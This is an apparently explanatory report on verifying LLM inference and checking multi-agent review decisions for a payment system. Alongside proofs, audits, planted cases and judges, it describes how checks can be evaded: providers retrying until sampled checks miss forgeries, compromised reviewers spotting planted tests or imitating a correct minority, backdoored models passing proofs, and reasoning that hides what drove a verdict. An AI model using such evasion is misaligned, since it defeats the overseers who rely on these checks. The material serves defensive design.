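*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways other than running a cheaper model that a provider can save money unnoticed. The provider can store the model's numbers with fewer digits, skip part of the computation, or return an old answer to a similar request. It can also cut off part of a long input, so a reviewer given nine files might approve them all after reading seven. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service might swap the model, or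 an attacker might tamper with the text it produces.

### Signed records

Checking starts with a record that ties an answer to an instance, a model and an input. For each review, the payment company asks the provider to sign a record with these fields:

- the reviewer's name and a hash of the model's weights (the weights are the numbers that training produced, and a hash is a short code that changes if anything in the data changes)
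- a hash of the complete input, including the instructions and all nine files
- the settings that affect the output, such as the amount of randomness
- a random number that the company chose for this request
- the answer

The random number stops the provider from passing off an old answer as a new one. The settings matter because the same weights can give different answers under different software. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, would also fix the software version, the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the rule for choosing each token. The company computes the input hash itself from the stored files, so it notices if the orchestrator left out a file. It keeps the records in a log where each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so that nobody can change an old entry without detection.

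A provider can sign a false record, just as a compromised worker can. But the signature keeps the provider from later denying what it claimed. If a later check shows that the stated model couldn't have produced the answer, the company has signed evidence of a false claim. A hash identifies a particular set of weights rather than a product name, so someone also has to confirm that the hash belongs to the model the company tested.

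### Running the computation again

A verifier can run the same model on the same input and compare the results, but rounding can make an honest provider fail this check. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

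Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, split long sums into pieces and add them in parallel. The order of addition affects rounding, and it depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles at once. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks next when two are nearly tied. The rest of the output may then differ too.

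Most verification methods therefore accept approximate matches, and a dishonest provider can hide small changes within the tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that this tolerance is often unnecessary. Repeated runs of two widely used, unmodified inference programs matched in every bit once Cankaya fixed the chip type, the software versions, the number format, the way the model was split across chips and the number of requests processed together. The contents of the other requests made no difference. The only truly random results came from certain routines for compressed models, in which parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

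Most of these conditions stay the same from one request to the next, so the provider only has to log the number of requests processed together, one integer per pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on a CPU and exactly reproduces the results of several GPU types, although most of its tests covered single parts of one small model, Qwen 3 4B. Alternatively, the provider can use software whose results don't depend on how many requests are processed together. One implementation reduced throughput by about 20%, though DeepSeek-V4's developers report negligible overhead for theirs when generating text.

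Whoever reruns the model needs its weights, so a customer can't do this for a closed model. The cost can be low, because the checker already has the answer. A model writes one token at a time, but it can read a finished text in a single parallel pass. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, put the cost of checking at about 1% of the original run. Their formula for this ratio is

prompt length ÷ (prompt length + answer length),

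which gives 1% only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. A payment reviewer that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 has a ratio of 95%. For such a task, checking an answer costs nearly as much as producing it.

*DiFR* (2025) offers two tests that allow for rounding differences. One compares the tokens the provider returned with the tokens the checker's own run picks using the same random seed. With 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, it reliably detects a misconfigured model, but the result applies to the whole batch and not to any single answer. The company could use it on a day's reviews from one provider. The other test compares *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while producing its output. It can detect small changes in precision from as little as one token, but the provider has to send the activations.

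### Compact records of activations

TOPLOC, a method for checking inference on rented machines, records only a small part of a model's activations because sending all of them would take far too much data. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the model's final layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. The checker runs the model over the finished text in one parallel pass and compares its own values with the record, allowing for rounding. In its published tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

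The checker still needs the weights, the full prompt and a GPU large enough for the model. A user without these must trust someone else to do the check. The record also covers only the final layer. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that resists tampering tailored to evade detection up to 48% better than the best earlier method that requires the checker to have a GPU.

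### Committing to a trace and opening parts of it

In another group of methods, the provider commits to all its intermediate results before it learns which ones the checker will examine. It arranges the values in a *Merkle tree* by hashing them in groups, then hashing those hashes, and so on until a single hash remains. Sending that hash commits the provider to every value. To reveal one value later, the provider sends it with the few hashes that connect it to the top of the tree.

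VeriLLM uses this idea in a network of computers that anyone may join. A worker answers the request and signs a commitment to the model's internal states. Randomly chosen verifiers then rerun the model over the finished text. Each verifier commits to its results before seeing anyone else's, as with sealed answers. A public program compares randomly chosen values, within a tolerance, and penalizes mismatches. A party that disputes the outcome can have a newly drawn group check it again. The method assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest, but it doesn't require an honest majority in each group.

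Verifiers have an incentive to skip the check, because nearly all the answers they receive are honest and approving one without looking takes no work. VeriLLM therefore makes checking jobs look the same as ordinary ones and requires verifiers to submit values they could only get by doing the check.

Rerunning the whole model isn't always necessary. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a few random paths through it. A neural network computes each activation aⱼ from earlier activations aᵢ and the weights wᵢⱼ between them:

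aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where φ is a fixed function. The checker picks a random output value and asks the provider to open it along with every activation that feeds into it. After checking the equation, it picks one of those activations at random and repeats the step, until it reaches the input. Checking isolated points works badly because two models' traces typically become inconsistent only in the later layers. A path ties the answer to the input.

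The provider's extra work takes milliseconds, where earlier cryptographic proofs took minutes. The test always distinguished two models that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge a convincing trace failed. But the guarantee covers only models whose behaviour differs substantially from the intended model's, so it doesn't cover a copy of the right model with a backdoor added. Opening values also reveals something about the weights.

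Anchuri and colleagues describe a method that takes less computation, for a user who has two providers, at least one of them honest. Both providers run the same model. If their answers differ, the user finds the first step at which their traces diverge by repeatedly halving the stretch of computation that contains it, then recomputes only that step. For a computation of a million steps, the search takes about 20 rounds. The payment company could do this with an open-weight model hosted by two firms, provided both use settings that give identical results.

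TensorCommitments, by Baser and colleagues, reduces the checker's work further. The provider commits to the activations in a form that keeps the structure of the model's layers, and the checker asks for proofs about the layers it considers most important to the output. For LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the time of an ordinary run for the provider and 0.12% for the checker, which needs no GPU. The scheme relies on a trusted party to generate its public parameters and keep the underlying secret hidden. The chance of missing a wrong output also depends on which layers the checker selects.

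All these methods fail if the provider can influence which parts are checked. Some systems compute the selection from the provider's own commitment, which saves a round of messages. A dishonest provider can then fabricate a result, see which parts the check would open, and try again until the check misses the false part. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. At that speed, a provider could get past a check that catches 95% of forgeries after about 20 attempts, which would take a quarter of a second.

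The payment company therefore records one commitment per request and only then draws the random number that determines the selection. A retry counts as the same request, because otherwise a provider could keep restarting until it got a favourable draw.

### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a model with a certain hash produces this answer from this input. The provider can keep its weights secret, and the checker doesn't need to rerun the model or trust any hardware. But the provider has to translate every step of the computation into equations and prove that they all hold.

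*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and uses a chain of hashes to show that one layer's output is the next layer's input. Proving a complete block of a very small model (128 numbers wide) took 94 seconds on one processor. For the smallest GPT-2, which is 768 numbers wide and has twelve blocks, Wang projects about 14 minutes if a GPU proves the blocks one after another, or 2 minutes with twelve GPUs.

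Two systems from November 2026 work with much larger models. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with researchers at several other institutions, proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters (weights) but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, and 17 seconds to check a proof for a 1,024-token request. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, or 94 times when the ordinary service is at its busiest.

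*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Proving a 16,384-token run took 398 seconds, so proving nine reviewers' runs of that length would take one GPU about an hour. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the method suits models whose weights are already public.

A buyer should ask which tokens a proof covers. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only that one token is the model's most likely continuation of the preceding text. A payment verdict may be a single token, but the reviewer usually reasons first. A dishonest provider could insert false reasoning that ends with "so this change is safe", and the real model would then write "merge". FlashProve can optionally check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Sable covers the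 whole reply, including the random choices and the point where it stops.

These proofs also apply to a modified model. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results are hard to prove, so FlashProve and Sable convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Accuracy can fall less than token agreement does. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The provider still has to serve the whole-number version, and the payment company has to measure that version's error rate instead of assuming it is 10%.

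Song tries to avoid the conversion by proving random samples of the ordinary computation, with an allowance for rounding. A provider can't evade this check by running the ordinary model alongside one that needs less compute if theLLM that needs less compute does enough of the work. But at the default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering both limits to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving. Even a 10% limit is far too loose for a vote, because changing "reject" to "merge" in a 500-token review alters only about 0.2% of the text.

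Lim and Yong's method also proves only a sample. It divides a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, always proves the first and last, and proves three others at random. If exactly one of the 161 chunks in between is false, the check finds it with probability

3 ÷ 161 = 1.86%.

Thirty-seven independent checks of the same fault would give a 50% chance of finding it, and 160 would give a 95% chance. Proving several requests together takes less time than proving them separately, by a factor of 6.5 for twelve requests on the small model TinyLlama. But all twelve share one random selection, so if that selection misses the false chunk, it misses it for all of them.

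### Secure hardware

Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or change. When this area starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key certified by the manufacturer. The client compares this hash with the one it expects, then sends its request through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. If the expected software checks the weights and signs each answer, the client knows which model replied without seeing its weights.

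The client has to trust the manufacturer's keys and design. Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such areas, for example by measuring small differences in timing. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the manufacturer's stated protection for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. The first exclusion matters more when the suspect is the provider, which has physical access to its own machines, than when it is an outside attacker.

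Large models often run on many chips at once and don't fit into the protected memory of one machine. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose AFTUNE, which uses the protected area only for audits. The provider runs the model at full speed on ordinary hardware and sends the client hashes of the values that pass between groups of layers. The client later chooses some groups to check, and the protected area loads their weights, reruns those groups and compares the results within a tolerance. This also works for closed models because the weights never leave the provider, but a fault in a group that the client didn't choose goes unnoticed.

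### Testing a model from the outside

Every method so far except rerunning an open model needs the provider's help. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) found only one defence against a dishonest provider that a customer can use alone, called *model equality testing*. The customer sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then uses a statistical test to judge whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate across a range of alterations was 77.4%.

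*One Token Is Enough* (2026) builds a fingerprint from how often a model gives each possible one-token answer to a prompt, so a check takes at most a few hundred tokens of output. The paper distinguishes three kinds of provider: those that swap models without looking at the requests, those that recognize published test prompts and send them to the real model, and those that imitate the real model's answer frequencies. The payment company can make its tests harder to recognize by sending old changes that look like ordinary review requests.

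A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights, so it can't produce reference answers itself. If it buys access through a reseller, it can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. If it buys directly from the developer, it can only compare current answers with earlier ones, which may reveal a change but can't show whether the original model was the one advertised. Both tests assess the service over many requests, so a provider that swaps the model for a single payment review can still pass.

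### Costs and coverage

The table compares methods that produce evidence about a particular answer. The researchers used different hardware and input lengths, so the times show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | Model | Provider's extra work | Checker's work | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | One parallel pass, with weights and GPU | Every change tried in its tests |
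| Random paths, Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | Milliseconds | A few paths | Models that behave very differently |
| TensorCommitments, Baser and colleagues | LLaMA2 | 0.97% of a run | 0.12% of a run | Tampering in the selected layers |
| Sampled proofs, Lim and Yong | Llama 2, 70 billion | 1,259 s for 5 of 163 chunks | 46 s | One false chunk 1.86% of the time |
| NanoZK, Wang | One block, 128 wide | 94 s | About 2 s | Any false step in the block |
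| Sable, Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 41 to 50 times a run | 19 s | Any wrong token in the reply |
| FlashProve, Pogorelec | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 72 to 94 times a run | 17 s | By default, one wrong token |
| Sampled proofs, Song | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 s | 10 ms | Runs at least half false |

The methods that take little compute are good at catching a provider that runs another model to save money, because the swap changes nearly every internal value. They are much worse at catching someone who alters one step or one word. For the payment company, that difference matters more than how much compute the methods take.

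### How many answers to audit

At these costs, most users will check only some of the answers. Suppose a provider returns 10,000 answers, *c* of them corrupted, and the company audits a random share *a* with a method that never misses. The chance of catching at least one corrupted answer is

1 − (1 − a)ᶜ.

With 100 corrupted answers and a 3% audit, this is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. With one corrupted answer, it is 3%.

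| Share audited | 1 corrupted answer | 10 corrupted answers | 100 corrupted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Random audits therefore deter a provider that would have to cheat often to save a worthwhile amount. Whether they deter a single theft depends on the punishment. An attacker who has a 3% chance of being caught profits on average unless the penalty is more than about 32 times the gain (0.97 ÷ 0.03). A provider with a large contract may have that much to lose, but an intruder who has broken into its servers probably doesn't.

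Checking only part of each audited answer further lowers the odds of detection. If the company audits 3% of answers and uses Lim and Yong's sampling on each, it finds a single false chunk in one answer with probability 0.03 × 0.0186, or about once in 1,800 cases. An audit that finds the swap a week after the merge helps identify the culprit, but the money may already be gone.

The company therefore verifies all the approvals it can before merging any change to code that moves money. It audits other changes at random, since providers could otherwise learn which reviews nobody checks. It reruns open-weight reviewers on its own machines, but for closed models it has to rely on whatever evidence the provider offers, signed records and outside tests. If one provider swaps its model anyway, that provider controls only three of the seven approvals a change needs to merge.

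### Valid proofs of wrong decisions

All these methods take the input as given. If a change contains text that misleads the model, the provider can still run the stated model correctly and produce a valid proof that it answered "merge". If the text misleads nine reviewers, all nine proofs can still be valid. Wang excludes poisoned data and misleading inputs from what NanoZK covers, along with any check of how the developer trained the model. A model with a hidden backdoor therefore passes as long as its weights match the published hash. Song likewise excludes checking whether outside tools return true information.

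A reviewer that opens files as it works makes many calls to the model, and each call's input contains what the tools returned earlier. A proof for each call shows that the model responded correctly to that input, but even if nobody has poisoned the code, a compromised orchestrator could have changed a file's contents before they reached the model. The company therefore has the program that opens files sign a hash of everything it returns, and compares those hashes with the inputs in the signed records. The comparison can confirm that the reviewer read the code in the proposed change, but the company needs a separate check to determine whether that code is safe to merge.

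## Checking that each decision was right

A *decision check* tests whether an answer is right, whichever model produced it. The table lists four kinds, starting with the one that proves the most when an answer passes. Many tasks allow only the weaker kinds.

| Check | Tasks that allow it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check by a program | Proofs, calculations, code with a precise specification | Whatever the specification or the tests leave out |
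| Planted cases with known answers | Long runs of similar decisions, such as reviews | An error in any particular live decision |
| Fresh derivation from the primary evidence | Questions with a short answer that a program can compare | Mistakes that both derivations share, and forged records |
| Judgment by a model | Almost any task, including reports and advice | Whatever would have misled the judge as a worker |

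### What a checker is worth

Suppose the workers get a share *w* of their answers wrong, and a checker catches a share *c* of the wrong answers but also rejects a share *r* of the right ones. Among the answers it accepts, the share that is wrong is

w(1 − c) ÷ [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − r)].

If 10% of answers are wrong, a checker that catches 80% of them and rejects 5% of the right ones leaves 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.855) = 2.3% of the accepted answers wrong. If the checker shares the workers' blind spots and catches only 50% of the wrong answers, 5.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. A builder should therefore measure the catch rate on mistakes the workers actually make, because a checker that does well on invented errors may do badly on real ones.

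*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting how many wrong patches a check detects and how many correct ones it keeps, along with unresolved cases and cost. False alarms matter most when errors are rare. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the better checker above raises about six false alarms for every real error it catches, and the people who handle its rejections may stop taking them seriously.

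Retries also weaken a checker. If a wrong answer has an independent 20% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 49% chance of being accepted within three attempts and an 89% chance within ten.

### Exact checks and their gaps

A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof, so a proof that passes establishes its conclusion. But someone has to choose the right conclusion to prove. For example, a proof that the payment code always charges the sum of the items doesn't show that the money goes to the right account. Recalculation suits figures that follow from known data by a fixed rule, such as interest or a currency conversion. It needs separate code, because reusing the original code would repeat any bug in it.

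Most software has no complete specification, so builders rely on tests, which cover only the inputs that someone chose. Random inputs help find accidental flaws. A flaw that affects a share *s* of transactions shows up in *n* random ones with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Ten thousand transactions almost certainly expose a flaw that affects one in a thousand, but have only a 1% chance of exposing one that affects one in a million. A thief who plants a flaw can choose a much rarer trigger, such as a single account number.

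Builders can check whether their tests catch faults by deliberately adding some to the code. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) gives the example of changing a "<" to a ">" and checking that at least one test fails. The share of added faults that the tests catch is called the *mutation score*. A perfect score may be impossible because some of these changes don't affect what the program does.

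A test can run a faulty line of code without detecting the fault. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by Claude ran 90.5% of the lines but caught 75.2% of the planted faults. Tests written by Codex caught 54.6%, and those written by people caught 56.6%. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test by GPT-5.4 that still passed after researchers replaced the whole body of an email-handling function with a command to return zero. The test used only messages that had already been processed, for which zero was the correct result.

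Agents often test their own work before they stop. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B repaired software and ran a test that passed. When the agent had chosen the right test file, 72% of its repairs also passed a set of hidden tests, compared with 60% when it had run other tests from the project.

Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable to its maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. This rejection rate isn't an error rate, because some objections concerned code quality and the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes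 that the projects had merged.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that about 30% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, are flawed. So when a test fails, it is worth checking the test before blaming the worker, particularly if the test came from another project or an older version of the code.

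### Planted cases with known answers

A planted case is one that the company mixes in with the live cases and already knows the right answer to. Planted cases show how well the reviewers and checkers are working this month, but not whether any particular live decision was right.

Suppose the company plants 60 flawed changes a month. A reviewer that errs 10% of the time misses six on average. If a provider swaps in a model that errs 25% of the time, the average rises to 15. By investigating every reviewer that misses at least 11, the company notices 91% of such swaps within the month and wrongly suspects 3.4% of sound reviewers. With nine reviewers, it would have a false alarm in roughly one month out of four. If it planted only 20 changes and investigated reviewers that missed at least five, it would notice 59% of the swaps.

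The planted changes have to look like ordinary work, or a compromised reviewer could spot them and review only those honestly. The company can build them from old changes by adding a new flaw to each. The merge program needs a private list of the planted changes, or it may merge one.

Planted errors also show roughly how much model reviewers catch. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song Tae-Eun, 2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One such review and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The scoring matched findings by location and keywords and may have missed some valid ones, but both figures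 are far below the 80% assumed above.

### Deriving the answer again

In a fresh derivation, a second instance answers the question from the original records, without seeing the proposed answer, the workers' reports or the votes. Ordinary code then compares its answer with the proposed one. The workers' arguments can't influence the second instance because it never sees them.

Suppose two instances choose between two possible answers, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time, and 1.2% of the agreed answers are wrong. If their errors are correlated enough that both are wrong in 4.5% of cases, about 5% of the agreed answers are wrong. To reduce this correlation, the second instance should run a different model from the workers and, if possible, use a different method.

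### Judgment by a model

Many reports and recommendations can't be checked against a short answer, so builders ask a model to judge them. The material a judge reads can matter more than how good the judge is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source material and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

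In one example, a system told a user that its sources gave no cost for adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this cautious answer passed it all three times. When the judge was shown the sources, it objected because one of them gave a price per square foot.

The judge doesn't need the whole source, since it kept 98% of its ability to find errors with only the most relevant 11%. Extra material can even make it less precise. Placing a correct reference summary beside the original news article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues committed to beforehand failed, so the measurements support these design choices better than the theory does.

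Revising answers on the advice of a poorly informed judge can make them worse. When the judge couldn't see the task's instructions, revision lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without feedback raised the share to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%. A judge should therefore quote evidence for each complaint, so that a program can at least check the quotation before the worker acts on the complaint.

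Studies disagree on how much different judges' mistakes overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges' errors overlapped heavily. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by a different kind of model, one built for scoring. But in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

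A low overlap between judges' errors doesn't prove that the errors are independent. If two judges each err on 20% of cases independently, both will be wrong on about 11% of the cases that at least one gets wrong. An overlap of 20% could therefore be well above chance, depending on the error rates. The judges in that study also erred in different directions. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements. A strict judge suits the payment company, which fears a bad merge more than a delay.

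### Overturning a majority

When the workers disagree, a checker can look at the point where their solutions diverge instead of reading everything. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits each agent's written solution into steps and merges steps with nearly the same meaning. This produces a tree in which solutions that begin alike share their first steps and branch where they differ. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of every branch, then picks the better-supported branch. The researchers trained the auditor on forks where one branch led to the known right answer, and balanced the examples so that siding with the larger group gave no advantage.

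The experiments used three agents running small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over four debate systems and four benchmarks, auditing scored about 3.2 percentage points higher than majority voting. A model that judged the complete solutions did slightly worse than majority voting in three of the four systems. The next table shows results on school mathematics, split by whether the majority was right. The last column covers only cases where the majority was wrong but at least one agent had the right answer.

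| Method | Right majorities kept | Wrong majorities corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Model judges the complete solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Model solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| Auditor compares branches | 97.3% | 65.4% |

At these rates, the auditor does more good than harm if there is at least one correctable wrong majority for every 24 right ones. For solving the problem again, the ratio must be about two correctable wrong majorities to three right ones, and for the judge, it must be three to two. Solving again did badly here because the solver was weak, so a builder should measure the solver's accuracy before using its answers to overrule a panel. Auditing also used about half as many tokens as either alternative.

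The gain shrinks as the workers improve. With the best model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, it was only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points on the same mathematics. Auditing also can't help when no worker has found the right answer. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, no worker had the right answer in 83.1% of the cases where the majority was wrong. Because the auditor reads what the workers write, a compromised worker might also win a fork with a well-argued false step. Yang and colleagues tested no dishonest agents.

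*Minority Sentinel* uses a small statistical classifier instead of language models to make the decision. Three agents from different vendors debated 1,754 questions and split two to one on 686 of them. The lone agent was right in 175 of these. The classifier estimates the chance that the lone agent is right from 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed sides, whether the lone agent kept its position, and how much support each side's arguments received.

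It overturned only 48 majorities, nine of them wrongly, which raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. GPT-4o, acting as arbiter on the same debates, overturned 164, 94 of them wrongly, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Always siding with the lone agent would have lowered accuracy by 19 points.

The benefit may be smaller in practice. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was at most 1.1 points. In six of the nine wrong reversals, an honest but mistaken minority had looked much like a correct one, so an attacker who knew the features could imitate a correct minority by instructing a compromised agent to hold its position and keep adding new arguments. The payment company would use such a classifier only to block merges that the agents had approved.

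### What written reasoning proves

A reviewer's written reasoning can point to errors that others can check. If it identifies a line of code that charges a customer twice, anyone can test that line, no matter how the reviewer actually reached its verdict. The reasoning can also be used as evidence of how the reviewer decided, but it is much weaker for that purpose.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the order of multiple-choice options lowered accuracy by up to 36%, but the models' explanations never mentioned the order. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a result in which models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned relying on a planted hint less than 20% of the time. A model may also keep writing reasoning long after its answer is fixed.

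Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes. A reviewer probably doesn't need it to approve a corrected spelling mistake, but may need it to follow an amount through nine files. A builder can test whether the reviewer needs its reasoning by inserting an error into one step and letting the model continue. If the verdict stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step. Monitors of AI agents often read this reasoning along with the agents' actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties such monitoring depends on are weakening in frontier models.

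The company therefore investigates if a reviewer writes that it will ignore a flaw, but doesn't clear a reviewer just because its reasoning looks careful.

### Which decisions to check

Good checks often take too many resources to apply to every decision. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) shows when the obvious shortcut, checking close votes and trusting unanimous ones, fails.

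The study uses a mathematical model of nine workers who vote on a yes-or-no question. In 90% of cases, each worker errs 20% of the time, independently. The other 10% are *shared failures*, in which something misleads all the workers at once, such as a false document they all read. In these cases, each worker errs 80% of the time in one version of the model and 90% in the other. Nobody can tell from the votes which kind of case it is.

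Take the version with 90%. The workers are unanimously wrong almost only in shared failures, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9% of all cases. They are unanimously right almost only in ordinary cases, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8⁹ = 12.1%. So a unanimous vote is wrong with probability

3.9 ÷ (3.9 + 12.1) = 24%.

Applying Krishnamaneni and Kurni's formula to every possible vote gives the following chances that the majority is wrong.

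| Vote | Workers err 80% of the time in shared failures | Workers err 90% of the time in shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 26% | 21% |
| 6 to 3 | 11% | 4% |
| 7 to 2 | 10% | 6% |
| 8 to 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 9 to 0 | 10% | 24% |

In the version with 80%, close votes are the best ones to check. With a verifier that errs 2% of the time and a budget for checking about a quarter of cases, checking the closest votes reduces the error rate from 11.6% to 7.9%, while random checks reduce it to 9.1%. In the version with 90%, where the error rate without checks is 11.8%, checking the closest votes reduces it only to 10.0%, which is worse than the 9.4% from random checks. Checking the votes where a check is expected to remove the most errors, which means starting with the unanimous ones, reduces it to 6.7%.

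All this assumes that the shared failure doesn't mislead the verifier. If the verifier is always wrong when the shared failure occurs, checking every decision produces slightly more errors than checking none (11.8% against 11.6% in the version with 80%). It would then be better to check only the five-to-four votes, which lowers the error rate to 10.4%.

The votes are synthetic, and a company won't know its own failure rates in advance. But Yang and colleagues' experiments show that the danger is real. Unanimous answers were right only 38% of the time on MuSiQue and 77% on a set of trivia questions, and the auditor left every unanimous answer unchanged.

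The payment panel is an extreme case. Suppose, as before, that 2% of flawed changes fool every reviewer, and that each reviewer independently misses 8.2% of the rest. With seven approvals required and no compromised reviewers, fewer than one flawed change in a million gets exactly seven or eight approvals. Nearly every flawed change that merges has all nine approvals, so a human who read only the changes that narrowly passed would miss almost all the flawed ones.

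### A checking plan for the payment review

The company can combine these checks as follows:

1. A program runs the change on 10,000 generated transactions in a sealed-off copy of the system. It adds up all balances before and after, recalculates every charge in whole cents with separate code, and compares each recipient with the order. A mismatch blocks the merge, whatever the vote.
2. The program then breaks the changed lines one at a time. If the tests miss more than a tenth of these faults, the company adds tests before the change can merge. Tests that arrive with the change don't count, because an attacker with a programmer's account could have written them.
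3. An instance that has seen neither the code nor the votes reads the written payment rules and works out what 50 sample orders should cost. Ordinary code compares its figures with what the changed software charges.
4. A model judge reads the changed code, the relevant rules and the reviewers' objections, and has to cite a line for each complaint. It can block a change but can't approve one.
5. A human reads every change to code that moves money. For other code, a human reads a random sample of approvals from each vote count, unanimous ones included. Once the company knows which counts hide the most errors, it shifts its reading there.
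6. Each month, the company plants 60 flawed changes and investigates any reviewer that misses at least 11.

The judge is the easiest part to drop. Requiring seven approvals already rejects 5.3% of sound changes, and a judge that wrongly blocks another 5% would bring the total to about 10%. The company keeps the judge only if it catches flaws in the planted changes that the panel and the programs miss.

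For ordinary mistakes, if the programs catch three quarters of the flawed changes that fool all nine reviewers, and the human catches half of the rest, the share of flawed changes that merge falls from 2% to 0.25%. But if only one account number triggers the theft, the random transactions will almost certainly miss it, and the human's reading alone would reduce the share only to 1%.

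## Testing the whole system and tracing a fault to its source

The payment company has mostly measured its reviewers, voting rule and checks one at a time, but a fault can arise from how they interact. If the vote counter treated a missing answer as an approval, for example, the reviewers would pass every test and the system would still merge bad code. *Fault injection* means making parts of a system fail on purpose and observing what the whole system does.

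### Making chosen parts fail

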